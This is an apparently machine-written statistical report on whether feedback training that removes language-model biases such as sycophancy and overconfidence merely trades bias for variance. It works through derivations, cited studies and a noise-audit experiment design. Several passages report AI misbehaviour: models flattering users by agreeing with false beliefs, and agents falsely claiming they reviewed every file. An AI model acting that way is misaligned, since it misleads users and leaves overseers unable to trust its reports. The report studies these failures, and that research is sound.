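# When correcting a model's bias through feedback raises variance and leaves total error unchanged

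## The claim, and what bias, variance and total error mean

The large language models behind chat assistants make some errors in a known direction. They agree with users too readily, and they claim more confidence or more finished work than their record supports. Developers use feedback to train models out of these biases, and often judge the result by an average, such as how often the model agrees or how close its stated confidence is to its real success rate. But the average can improve while individual answers get no closer to the truth, because errors that once fell on one side of the right value now fall on both. This report examines a stronger hypothesis, which has not been established, that feedback lowers the average error only by scattering the outputs, so that total error stays the same.

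### A worked case

Suppose a model answers each question in a set correctly on 70% of attempts and states its confidence each time, from 0 to 100. It should report 70 every time, but its reports average 85, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from their own average) of 8. The average squared distance from 70 is then 15² + 8² = 225 + 64 = 289.

After developers correct the overconfidence, the reports average exactly 70, but their standard deviation has grown to 17. The average squared distance from 70 is 0² + 17², which is again 289. The bias is gone, but a typical report is still about 17 points from the truth.

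These numbers are only an illustration, and some real models are more biased. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of several language models, average stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small instruction-tuned models that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Models can also be underconfident. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked the model DeepSeek Flash how likely its own finished answers were to be correct. Its estimates averaged 77.6%, but 90.9% of the answers were right.

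### Why the two parts add up

Let x be one output, t the correct value and m the average output. Then

x − t = (x − m) + (m − t)

and squaring both sides gives

(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)².

Now average over all the outputs. The middle term vanishes, because m − t is a constant and x − m averages zero by the definition of m. What remains is

mean squared error = (m − t)² + average of (x − m)² = bias² + variance.

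Bias, in the statistical sense rather than the sense of social prejudice, is the average signed gap between the outputs and the correct value. It is +15 before the correction. Variance is the average squared distance of the outputs from their own mean. It is 64 before the correction and 289 after it. Total error is the mean squared error.

The derivation treats t as fixed. If someone instead scores each report against what happened on that attempt, with 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the target is random and the error has an additional term. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives a short proof that, for a fixed prediction e and a random outcome with mean μ and variance v, the expected squared error is v + (μ − e)². Statisticians call v the irreducible error because no fixed prediction can have a lower expected squared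 error. For an event with a 70% chance, v on this scale is 70 × 30 = 2,100. The worked case would therefore score 2,100 + 289 = 2,389 both before and after the correction, as long as the reports do not tend to be higher on the attempts that succeed. If they do, the expected error falls by twice the covariance between report and outcome. The irreducible error is about seven times the remaining 289, so a small test could easily miss a real change in that remainder. Right-or-wrong answers also need their own error decomposition.

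### How feedback training works

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A pretrained Llama model gave George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and produce fragments of a web page. Tülu 3, a model with further training, stopped after giving the name and the dates of both terms.

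Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest form of further training. Developers still train the model to predict the next token, but on a curated set of prompts with good responses. To correct a known error, they add responses that avoid it, such as one that politely disagrees with a user who has the facts wrong.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, works from comparisons. People see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, so that the predicted chance of a rater preferring answer y to answer y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is a curve that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The whole procedure aims to maximize

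average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. Commercial training combines several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the factors in the company's reward signals, and the company chooses the weights.

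Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but needs no separate reward model. For each answer in a pair, it computes a log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the starting model. The training loss is −log σ(β × (log-ratio of the preferred answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer)). It falls as the model raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's.

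The correct value t appears in none of these formulas. Preference training rewards whatever raters prefer, so the model can pick up a leaning they share. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that, under light training pressure, agreement with users' false beliefs grows if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. The size of the change also scales with p(1 − p), where p is the starting model's probability of agreeing. This is the variance of a yes-or-no behavior, so the variance already present limits how far the reward can move the average. Their theorem covers any behavior, so the limit applies to corrections too. In their idealized setting, if a model always agrees with a false claim, reweighting its answers cannot teach it to disagree.

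### Sycophancy and overclaiming

Sycophancy means shifting an answer toward what the user seems to want without evidence that warrants the shift. A simple test puts the line "I think the answer is B" in front of a multiple-choice question whose answer is C. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) ran tests of this sort on 13 versions of open models, from the pretrained stage to the released product. It measured how much the added line reduced the model's log-odds lead for its own answer over the suggested one, and called this reduction the push. The answer can flip to B only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. The flip rate can therefore fall either because the model gives the user's claim less weight, or because it gives the claim the same weight but has a larger original lead.

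Yao and colleagues also found that the one name covers two behaviors, so a correction aimed at one may not affect the other. Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects ("Are you sure?") was largely absent from pretrained models but appeared in every version with later training.

Feedback can increase sycophancy as well as reduce it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that validated users' doubts and fueled their anger, and withdrew it within days. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and the update's other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

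Overclaiming means stating more confidence, knowledge or success than the model's record supports. The overconfident reports in the worked case are one form. Another is an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) reporting that it has read a file it never opened. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models file-review jobs and checked the final reports against the logs. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, it explicitly claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. This failure differs from sycophancy because no user had expressed a view for the agent to echo.

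The measured rate of overclaiming depends partly on who is judging. In *K-Bench* (2026), which scored agents on real scientific requests, at least one of three judges flagged overclaiming in 54.4% of runs, but all three flagged it in only 12.9%. Feedback based on ratings like these therefore varies between judges, even before it is used to correct a model.

### Three premises

The claim joins three statements, and each needs its own test:

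- The correction lowers bias.
- The correction raises variance.
- The rise in variance equals the fall in squared bias.

Evidence about bias, variance or total error is not evidence about the other two. A study may show that a model agrees with false claims less often but not report how much its answers vary. Another may find that training changed the spread of answers without comparing any of them to a correct value.

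The third statement is by far the most demanding. In the worked case squared bias falls by 225, so variance has to rise by 225, from 64 to 289, to leave total error unchanged. This requires a standard deviation of exactly 17. If the standard deviation had stayed at 8, total error would have dropped to 64. At 12 it would have been 144, about half the original, and at 20 it would have risen to 400. The decomposition is an identity that holds for any bias and any variance, so it does not make one rise when the other falls. Exact cancellation is therefore a coincidence unless some mechanism produces it, and anyone who claims it as a general rule needs to explain that mechanism.

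On a bounded scale, a rise in variance cannot cancel out the removal of a large bias. The smallest gap in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* is 60 points, which gives a squared bias of 3,600 if accuracy is treated as a single fixed target. Confidence stops at 100, so accuracy can be at most 40, and reports between 0 and 100 that average 40 have a variance of at most 40 × 60 = 2,400. Removing the whole bias would therefore lower total error, however widely the reports then scattered.

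### Variance over what?

The worked case left out where the 17 points of spread come from. Several sources could produce the same figure, and its meaning depends on which one did.

One is resampling. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured variance chiefly in this sense, with at least 30 samples per question in most of their tests. They define error-incoherence as variance's share of total error. In the worked case, correction raises that share from 22% to 100% while total error stays the same. If the spread comes from resampling, the correction still helps, because averaging several answers reduces independent scatter but not bias. The mean of four corrected reports has a squared error of about 72, compared with 225 + 16 = 241 for four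 uncorrected ones. Resampling does not expose every mistake, though. When Meyer and colleagues drew three more answers to each question, DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine errors all three times.

Rewording a prompt is another source of variance. Meyer and colleagues held the answers to 99 questions fixed and asked again, in equivalent words, for the confidence in each. The stated probability changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, which moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. *Latent Coherence* (2026), a study of whether models' probability judgments fit together, shows how to separate this variation from real error. It words each item three ways and models each measured inconsistency as the sum of a stable part, which belongs to the item, and a part that changes with the phrasing.

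Retraining gives a third kind of variance, the kind usually meant in classical statistics. Training the same recipe again with a different random seed or a fresh draw of the data yields a different model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The error bar usually quoted for a test of that size, ±3.4 points, covers only the variation due to which questions are on the test. The spread between runs can also be small. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports tightly grouped results from five runs on different draws of training documents, in one setting on one model. A developer deciding whether a correction works has to account for this variance, although a user of a single released model never sees it.

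Finally, outputs differ from case to case. Suppose the corrected model reports 87 on half of the questions and 53 on the other half, and never wavers on any of them. Its reports average 70 with a standard deviation of 17, exactly as before, yet there is no randomness in them at all. They contain two stable errors of opposite sign, and averaging repeated answers to any one question would do nothing. (Noise audits, which have several judges assess the same cases, sort such differences into level, pattern and occasion noise.)

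If the model is instead right 87% of the time on the first half of the questions and 53% on the second, its overall accuracy is still 70%, but the same reports now have no error. Their spread of 17 points reflects which questions are hard. A claim that a correction "raised variance" is therefore incomplete without the source of the variation, and where cases differ, each output needs to be compared with the correct value for its own case.

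## When removing bias must raise variance, and when it need not

A developer has to measure a bias before removing it, and error in that measurement is the simplest way for a correction to add variance. Kuhn notes in *Don't just debias* that subtracting an incorrect estimate of the bias adds the estimate's error to the variance of the result. A short calculation shows when the correction is worth making.

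### Subtracting an estimated bias

Suppose a model's outputs have bias b and variance σ². The developer estimates the bias as b + e, where the error e averages zero, has variance v and is independent of the outputs' own scatter. The developer then subtracts a fraction c of this estimate from every output. For an output x with original mean m, the remaining error is

(1 − c)b + (x − m) − ce.

The three parts are uncorrelated, so averaging the square gives

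mean squared error = (1 − c)²b² + σ² + c²v.

With no correction the error is b² + σ², and with full correction it is v + σ², so full correction helps only if b² > v. If b² = v, full correction removes all the bias but leaves total error unchanged, as hypothesized. A weaker correction would still reduce the error in that case. Subtracting half the estimated bias gives an error of b²/4 + v/4 + σ², which equals b²/2 + σ² when b² = v. This is b²/2 less than the error with no correction.

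Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the best fraction, c = b²/(b² + v). The first and last terms then sum to b²v/(b² + v), which is smaller than both b² and v. So if there is any bias, some correction lowers total error. Exact cancellation occurs only when the developer subtracts twice the best fraction.

Near the best fraction, total error barely changes with c. If a developer already corrects by about the right amount, correcting slightly more reduces squared bias by almost as much as it raises variance. The claim can therefore be nearly true of a small extra correction to a well-tuned system, even if the first correction was a large improvement.

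The formula is only a simplified model of preference training, which does not subtract a number. The penalty on moving away from the starting model has a similar effect to a small c, because it limits how far noisy feedback can shift the outputs.

### How many graded answers a correction needs

The overconfident model in the worked case has a bias of 15 points, so b² = 225. Its reports have a variance of 64, which brings total error before correction to 289. To estimate the bias, the developer compares the average report with the share of answers that are right. The average report is easy to measure because it needs no grading. The noise comes mainly from the grades, which have a variance of 2,100. With n graded answers, the variance v of the bias estimate is about 2,100/n. This equals b² when n is 9.3, so full correction leaves total error roughly unchanged at about ten graded answers.

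| Graded answers | Variance of the bias estimate | Total error after full correction | Best fraction | Total error at the best fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 420 | 484 | 35% | 211 |
| 10 | 210 | 274 | 52% | 173 |
| 25 | 84 | 148 | 73% | 125 |
| 100 | 21 | 85 | 91% | 83 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 66 | 99% | 66 |

A test set of only a hundred graded answers is enough to remove most of the avoidable error. So if correcting one overall offset leaves total error unchanged, measurement error is a poor explanation.

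Separate corrections for many contexts add far more variance. Suppose the developer has 1,000 graded answers spread evenly over 100 subjects. The model is right 70% of the time in every subject, but its reports average 95 in half the subjects and 75 in the rest, so the biases are 25 and 5. Subtracting one global offset of about 15 leaves a 10-point error in every subject, and total error is 64 + 100 + 2 = 166. Separate offsets remove that error, but each is estimated from only ten answers, so total error is 64 + 210 = 274. In the subjects where the bias was only 5 points, separate correction raises total error from 89 to 274. With ten subjects instead of 100, each offset would be estimated from 100 answers, and separate correction would give a total error of 85, compared with 166 for the global offset.

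In *On lower bounds for the bias-variance trade-off*, Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber (2023) make the same point about statistical models in general: n observations shared among p unknowns leave n/p observations for each.

Within one subject, the error in an offset shifts every report equally, so averaging repeated answers does not reduce it. That error would change only if the developer repeated the correction with newly graded answers. Across subjects, some offsets are too high and others too low, so a model that was overconfident nearly everywhere becomes overconfident in some subjects and underconfident in others, as the hypothesis describes.

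Developers can reduce the added variance by pooling data across subjects. In the example with 100 subjects, they could subtract the global offset and then only a fraction of each subject's estimated difference from it. The best fraction is 100/(100 + 210), about a third, which lowers total error to about 134, less than with either method alone. The James–Stein estimator, which Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber discuss, chooses such a fraction from the data. With at least three unknowns and normally distributed noise, its expected total error is never higher than that of separate, unshrunk estimates.

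For a single bias there is no such guarantee, because the best fraction depends on b, which the developer does not know. *Automated Bias-Variance Trade-Off* (Meng, 2010) analyzed a proposal from genetics that weights a biased estimate against an unbiased one, using an estimate of the unknown squared bias. In Meng's test case, the compromise beat the unbiased estimate when there was no bias to correct, but could do worse when there was. The same happens with the correction formula if the errors are normally distributed. When b² = v, the fraction calculated from the estimated squared bias leaves an error of about 0.78v on top of σ², compared with 0.5v for the ideal fraction and v for full correction. When the bias is twice its standard error, the estimated fraction leaves about 1.18v, which is worse than full correction.

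### Stretching a compressed scale

Some biases vary with the quality of the work instead of being a constant offset. A judge who avoids extreme scores, for example, rates excellent work too low and poor work too high. Suppose work of true quality q receives an average score of 50 + k(q − 50), where k is between 0 and 1. To undo the compression, a developer divides each score's distance from 50 by k. This removes the bias but also divides the noise by k, which multiplies the noise variance by 1/k², or by four if k is one half.

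If k = ½ and the noise has a standard deviation of 6, work of quality 90 gets an average score of 70, with a squared error of 400 + 36 = 436. Rescaling lowers this to 144. Work of quality 60 gets an average score of 55, with a squared error of 25 + 36 = 61, and rescaling raises this to 144. The overall effect depends on how much quality varies. If quality has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 21, the average total error is 144 with or without rescaling. A weaker correction also does better here, since multiplying the scores' distances from 50 by 1.5 instead of 2 lowers the error to 108.

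This extra noise differs from score to score, unlike the error in an offset, so averaging several independent scores reduces it. The same arithmetic applies when developers rescale automated judges' scores before using them as feedback.

The Cramér–Rao bound, a classical result, shows that cleverer processing of the same data cannot always avoid this cost. Under standard conditions, any estimator has

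variance ≥ (1 + B′)²/F,

where B′ is the rate at which its bias changes as the true value changes, and F, the Fisher information, measures how sharply the data distinguish nearby true values. For the compressing judge 1 + B′ equals k, so the minimum variance is k²/F. For an unbiased estimator it is 1/F, which is larger by the same factor of 1/k². A constant offset has B′ = 0, so removing it does not raise the minimum. And if a judge exaggerates differences, k is above 1 and undoing the exaggeration reduces the noise.

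This fits the more general conclusion of MacKinnon and Smith, in *Approximate Bias Correction In Econometrics*, that whether reducing bias raises variance, or even mean squared error, depends on how the bias changes with the true value. Sometimes bias and variance both fall. *Efficient implementation of median bias reduction with applications to general regression models* (2020) reports that one adjustment, in simulations with 20 observations, changed the bias of a parameter estimate from 0.54 to −0.08 and lowered its root mean squared error from 1.15 to 0.95. These figures imply that variance fell from about 1.03 to 0.90.

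Statisticians often estimate bias with the bootstrap. They draw new samples from their data, with replacement, recalculate the estimate on each, and treat the average shift from the original estimate as the bias. Montana State University's *Resampling Methods*, a set of course notes, warns that this bias estimate often has a large variance. It cites the statisticians Efron and Tibshirani's rule of ignoring a bias smaller than a quarter of the standard error. Squared bias is then less than a sixteenth of the variance, so removing the bias would reduce total error only slightly.

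*A Real Example that Illustrates Interesting Properties of Bootstrap Bias Correction* (Jeske and Sampath, 2003) describes a real problem in which bootstrap correction lowers or raises total error depending on the distribution assumed for the data. A textbook case of this is estimating a variance from ten observations by averaging their squared distances from the sample mean, which gives a result 10% too low on average. Bootstrap correction multiplies the estimate by 1.1, which removes nearly all the bias but multiplies the estimate's own variance by 1.21. If the true variance is 1, total error rises from 0.190 to 0.218 when the data are normally distributed, but falls from 0.028 to 0.022 when each observation takes one of two equally likely values.

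### When no unbiased estimate exists

Some quantities cannot be estimated without bias from the available data. *The Price of Bias Reduction when there is no Unbiased Estimate* (Doss and Sethuraman, 1989) proves that, in such cases, any sequence of estimators whose biases shrink to zero must have variances that grow to infinity.

For example, no estimator based on a fixed number of coin flips is unbiased for the coin's odds. If a coin lands heads with probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), which grow without limit as p approaches 1. Ten flips can give anything from zero to ten heads, so an estimator is a list of 11 numbers, one for each outcome. As p approaches 1, the average estimate approaches the number listed for ten heads. That number is finite, so the average cannot match the odds for every p. Lengyel's *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter* recounts Kolmogorov's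 result that n flips allow unbiased estimates only of polynomials in p of degree n or less, which include p itself but not the odds.

The theorem of Doss and Sethuraman is easy to prove in this case. If the variance stayed bounded while the bias went to zero, the 11 numbers would stay bounded too. Some subsequence of the lists would then converge to a list with no bias, but no such list exists.

A common estimate of the odds of heads is heads/(tails + 1). With ten flips and p = 0.5, it averages 0.999, close to the true odds of 1. With p = 0.9, it averages 5.86, although the true odds are 9, and its total error is about 19.8 (9.8 from squared bias and 9.9 from variance). One way to remove the bias at p = 0.9 is to raise the estimate for ten heads from 10 to 19, but this raises the variance from 9.9 to 54.3 and nearly triples the total error.

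An unbiased estimate of the odds is possible if the number of flips can vary. Mendo (2024), in *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy*, gives one that uses two separate sequences of flips, the first ending after a set number of heads and the second after a set number of tails. One version guarantees a typical error below 20% of the true odds, whatever p is. It needs 104 flips on average for a fair coin and 280 when p is 0.9.

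Even with fixed data, the theorem describes what happens as bias approaches zero, and a large reduction short of that can lower total error. DasGupta and Rubin (2004), in *Estimation of Binomial Parameters when Both n, p are Unknown*, studied a problem like counting animals from the air when each survey misses an unknown share of them, and proved that no unbiased estimate of the total exists. One simulation had 100 animals and 15 surveys, each of which spotted each animal with probability 0.3. The largest single count averaged 38.1 and had a mean squared error of 3,837, nearly all of it squared bias. A bias-corrected version averaged 93.4 with a mean squared error of 386. These figures imply that variance rose from about 5 to about 340, as the claim predicts, but total error fell by 90% instead of staying the same. A rival estimator had less bias, averaging 96.6, but a higher mean squared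 error of 878.

### Bounds that apply to every method

In *Notes on the bias-variance trade-off phenomenon*, Chen (2004) quantified how much reducing bias can raise variance, using an inequality that limits an estimator's mean in terms of its variance. Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber apply similar inequalities to problems with very many unknowns. Their argument compares two possible truths. An estimator with little bias must have clearly different averages under the two. If the data look almost the same under both, the estimator must react strongly to small differences in the data, which gives it high variance.

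One of their problems is to estimate the height of an unknown curve at a single point from noisy data. Averaging over a wide neighborhood mixes in parts of the curve with different heights, which causes bias. A narrow neighborhood leaves more noise. For a sufficiently broad class of curves with limited steepness, and methods whose bias is not too large, they prove that

largest bias × largest variance ≥ constant/n,

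where n measures the amount of data and "largest" means over all the curves allowed. Halving the largest bias therefore doubles the lower limit on the largest variance.

This trade-off is real, but total error changes along it. If constant/n is 0.002 and a method reaches the limit, a bias of 0.2 comes with a variance of 0.01, so squared bias plus variance is 0.05. The sum falls to 0.03 at a bias of 0.1, then rises to 0.0425 at a bias of 0.05. Reducing bias therefore lowers total error at first and then raises it, as with the correction fraction c. Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber also find that the strength of the trade-off varies widely between problems. Models with a fixed, modest number of unknowns typically have no such trade-off and may allow unbiased estimates with finite variance.

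### What better information changes

These bounds apply to large neural networks too, because they cover every method that works from the same data. But training can change what information a model uses. The model may learn to look up a source, check its own calculation or use evidence in the prompt that it used to ignore. In the Cramér–Rao bound, doubling the information F halves the minimum variance, so an estimator with more information can have both less bias and less variance. No theorem rules this out for feedback training in general.

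A correction can lower both bias and variance by removing a bad source of information. Suppose users ask a model for a number and mention their own guesses. The model's own estimate is unbiased, with a standard deviation of 8. The guesses average 20 too high, with a standard deviation of 20, and their errors are independent of the model's. A sycophantic model answers halfway between its estimate and the guess. Its bias is 10 and its variance over users and repeated answers is 16 + 100 = 116, so its total error is 10² + 116 = 216. If training teaches it to ignore the guess, bias falls to zero and variance to 64.

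If the guesses have a standard deviation of 10 instead, the sycophantic model's variance is only 16 + 25 = 41, because averaging two independent numbers cancels some of their noise. Ignoring the guess then raises variance to 64, in line with the second premise, but total error still falls from 141 to 64.

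## Measuring noise before and after a correction

The examples so far assumed we knew a model's bias and variance. A developer has to measure both to find out whether a real correction lowered bias but raised variance. Organizations face the same problem with human judgment, and a method designed for them also works for models with some changes.

### The noise audit

In a noise audit, several people who do interchangeable work independently judge the same realistic cases, and the auditor measures how much their answers differ. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein recommend the method in their 2021 book *Noise*. The auditor does not need to know the right answers. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from the book, compares judgments to shots at a target. Someone looking at the back of the target can't see the bull's-eye but can see how scattered the holes are as easily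 as from the front.

The best-known audit took place at an insurance company. Its measure, which Kahneman describes in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), is the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' premiums divided by the average of the two. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise* discusses quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, which differ by $7,200, or 55% of their $13,100 average. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021) reports a median of 55% for the company's underwriters and 43% for its claims adjusters. In a survey of 828 senior executives in various industries, the median expected variation was 10%. If premiums are roughly normally distributed, a median difference of 55% implies a standard deviation of nearly 60% of the average premium.

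These percentages measure only scatter. If every underwriter had charged twice the right premium, the percentages would have been the same. A noise audit can therefore show whether a correction raised variance, but measuring bias and total error also requires knowing the correct answers.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The book classifies noise by source. Level noise is the variation between judges' averages. Kahneman and his coauthors cite a study of randomly assigned asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%.

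Stable pattern noise comes from judges' lasting reactions to particular kinds of case. In *Using Algorithms in Governance*, Sunstein (2023) imagines a judge who is reluctant to grant disability benefits for depression but not for chronic pain, and a colleague with the opposite tendency. The two could grant benefits equally often and still disagree about most claimants.

Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's answers to the same case at different times. Software developers who estimated the same task on two separate days gave figures that differed by 71% on average.

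As Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, explain, the book first splits noise into level and pattern noise and treats occasion noise as part of the latter. A review, Los Angeles Review of Books' *Noise*, sets out the finer split. If "pattern" means only the stable part, then

mean squared error = bias² + level² + pattern² + occasion².

Each noise term is a standard deviation, so its square is a variance. The variances add because the three effects are uncorrelated.

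This equation omits case-specific bias, an error that all the judges share on some cases but not others. If they all rate one case 10 points too high and another 10 points too low, every term on the right is zero. To include such errors, the auditor has to square the bias on each case and average the squares. The result equals the square of the overall bias plus the variance of the shared errors across cases.

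An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and count real differences between cases as noise. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 100 sentences that annotators label plausible (1) or implausible (0). If everyone agrees that 60 are plausible and 40 are not, there is no noise, but the paper's first formula for pattern noise gives 0.49. The formula measures how much the average label varies across sentences, and it should vary because some sentences are plausible and others are not. Where correct answers exist, an auditor can avoid this problem by analyzing each output's error instead of the output itself.

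### From judges to language models

One training run is the natural counterpart of a judge. Level noise is the variation in average error between models trained with the same recipe. Pattern noise is each run's stable reaction to particular cases or wordings. Occasion noise is the variation when one model answers the same prompt repeatedly.

A language model that picks its words partly at random can give different answers to the same prompt. Sunstein's argument that algorithms cannot be noisy, because they give the same answer every time, therefore holds for a fixed rule but not for such a model. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero makes the answers more repeatable, though not perfectly so. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites tests at temperature zero in which the computing infrastructure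 alone caused accuracy to vary, with standard deviations of up to nine percentage points.

The comparison with judges is imperfect because a defendant may get any of several judges, while a user normally works with one released model, so that model's level and pattern errors are part of its bias.

Wording needs its own term in the analysis. If one run misreads a phrase that other runs understand, the error is pattern noise, but if every run misreads it, the error comes from the phrase. Users who happen to choose that phrase will then get worse answers than others asking the same thing.

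Successive versions, or models from different companies, are not random draws from one training recipe. Messing treats the choice of model as fixed because researchers usually pick models deliberately. But *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares the scores seven models gave to the same texts and treats the models as a sample from a wider population. In a test of a correction, the difference between the old and new versions is the effect under study, so it should not count as level noise.

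Occasion noise is easier to measure in models than in people. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts, but a model can answer the same question from scratch any number of times.

### Equal error from different sources

Suppose a developer trains several models with an old recipe and several more with a correction added. Under the old recipe, bias is 12 points, level noise 3 and pattern noise 4. With the correction, bias is 3, level noise 4 and pattern noise 12. Neither group has occasion noise or case-specific bias shared by all the runs. Mean squared error is 144 + 9 + 16 = 169 before the correction and 9 + 16 + 144 = 169 after it, so the root mean squared error is 13 both times.

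| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average error over all runs and cases | 12 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of repeated answers to one prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of average error between runs | 3 | 4 |
| Standard deviation of errors across cases within one run | 4 | 12 |
| Root mean squared error | 13 | 13 |

A developer who tracked only the average error would report a 75% improvement and miss the new error. Checking the answers case by case would reveal it. Resampling one prompt wouldn't expose it, because each model gives the same answer every time. Retraining would show little if the developer compared only the runs' overall averages.

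One run can show that its errors are widely spread, but it takes several to show whether other runs make the same errors. If the errors differ between runs, the developer can reduce them by averaging. Averaging the answers of four corrected runs would then cut mean squared error to 9 + 16/4 + 144/4 = 49, a root error of 7. Averaging four uncorrected runs would give 144 + 9/4 + 16/4, a root error of about 12.3. If all the corrected runs made the same mistakes on the same cases, averaging them would hardly help.

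### A before-and-after design

An experiment that can separate these possibilities needs six steps.

1. Choose cases with known answers and keep them out of training. For sycophancy, include questions on which the user is right as well as ones on which the user is wrong, or a model that has learned to contradict everybody will look cured. The answers should not come from the raters whose feedback trained the model. Human answer keys can be noisy too: Kejriwal and colleagues found that noise in the labels changed estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4 percent.
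2. Write several wordings of each case. Messing requires them to share the same task, inserted content, answer format and scoring method, so that they all measure the same thing.
3. Sample several answers to each wording, at the settings that users will have. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), resampling accounted for 10% to 34% of the variance in outputs, so with one answer per prompt, chance can look like an effect of the prompt. *MAWILE* (2026), a tool for auditing automated judges, repeats every original item before altering anything, which gives a baseline for ordinary variation.
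4. Apply the correction several times to the same starting model, changing the random seed and drawing a fresh sample of feedback each time.
5. Train a control group with the same number of runs, training steps and examples, but without the feedback that targets the error.
6. Test every model on the same prompts and compare them question by question. Wang works through the case of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. For two models near 50% accuracy, a comparison that ignores the pairing needs a gap of about 11 percentage points to reach statistical significance. Pairing the questions and averaging repeated answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

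The control group is essential because the starting model is a single model, with no between-run variance. Five corrected runs will nearly always differ from one another, so comparing them only with the starting model would make any correction seem to add variance. The control runs show how much variation the same amount of ordinary training produces, and whether that training changes the average error or the scatter of repeated answers.

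Level noise is the hardest part to estimate. If run averages are normally distributed, a variance estimated from five runs has a standard error of about 71% of its true value. A comparison between a level noise of 3 and one of 4 would need nearly 50 runs per group for an even chance of a significant result. Pattern noise is much easier to estimate because every case contributes information. With five runs and 200 cases, the standard error is about 5%, so a rise from 4 to 12 would be obvious.

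A small pilot can show where to spend the rest of the budget. In a safety test that Messing analyzed, the choice of automated judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error of the average score by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design with five wordings and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored against an answer key, differences between questions were the largest source of variance. Repetitions added little to the precision of the average, which was Messing's aim, but an experiment on a correction still needs at least two answers per prompt from each model to separate occasion noise from pattern noise.

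### Separating the components

The analysis starts from each output's error, its value minus the correct one. Leaving wording aside, a crossed random-effects model treats this error as a sum:

error = bias + case effect + run effect + run-by-case effect + repeat effect.

"Crossed" means that every run answers every case. "Random effects" means that the analysis estimates how much each kind of effect varies, treating the runs and cases as samples from larger populations. With n cases and k repeated answers per case from each run, three variances identify the noise terms:

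- Among repeated answers, the variance estimates occasion².
- Averaging the repeats for each run and case, then removing the run and case averages, leaves a variance that estimates pattern² + occasion²/k.
- Among the runs' overall averages, the variance estimates level² + pattern²/n + occasion²/(nk).

The analyst finds occasion² from the first, subtracts its share from the second to get pattern², and then does the same with the third. *Same Text, Different Numbers* uses this kind of calculation to separate differences between texts, overall differences between models, and the remaining variation. When every model scores every text, as in that paper, the results match those of restricted maximum likelihood, the standard method for fitting these statistical models. If wordings are included, the statistical model also has terms for wording and for its combinations with run and case. The analyst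 fits the statistical model to the corrected and control groups separately and compares each component between them.

Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, applied a crossed model to 12,933 answers about 20 brands, spanning eight languages, three AI providers and 15 prompts. An automated classifier scored each answer's sentiment from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral. The study had no correct values and tested no correction, so it measured neither bias nor total error. Its results still show how easily such an analysis can mislead.

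| Component | Share of variance, all languages | Share without English |
|---|---|---|
| Brand | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Language | 26.5% | 5.1% |
| Provider | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Prompt | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Residual | 69.3% | 91.3% |
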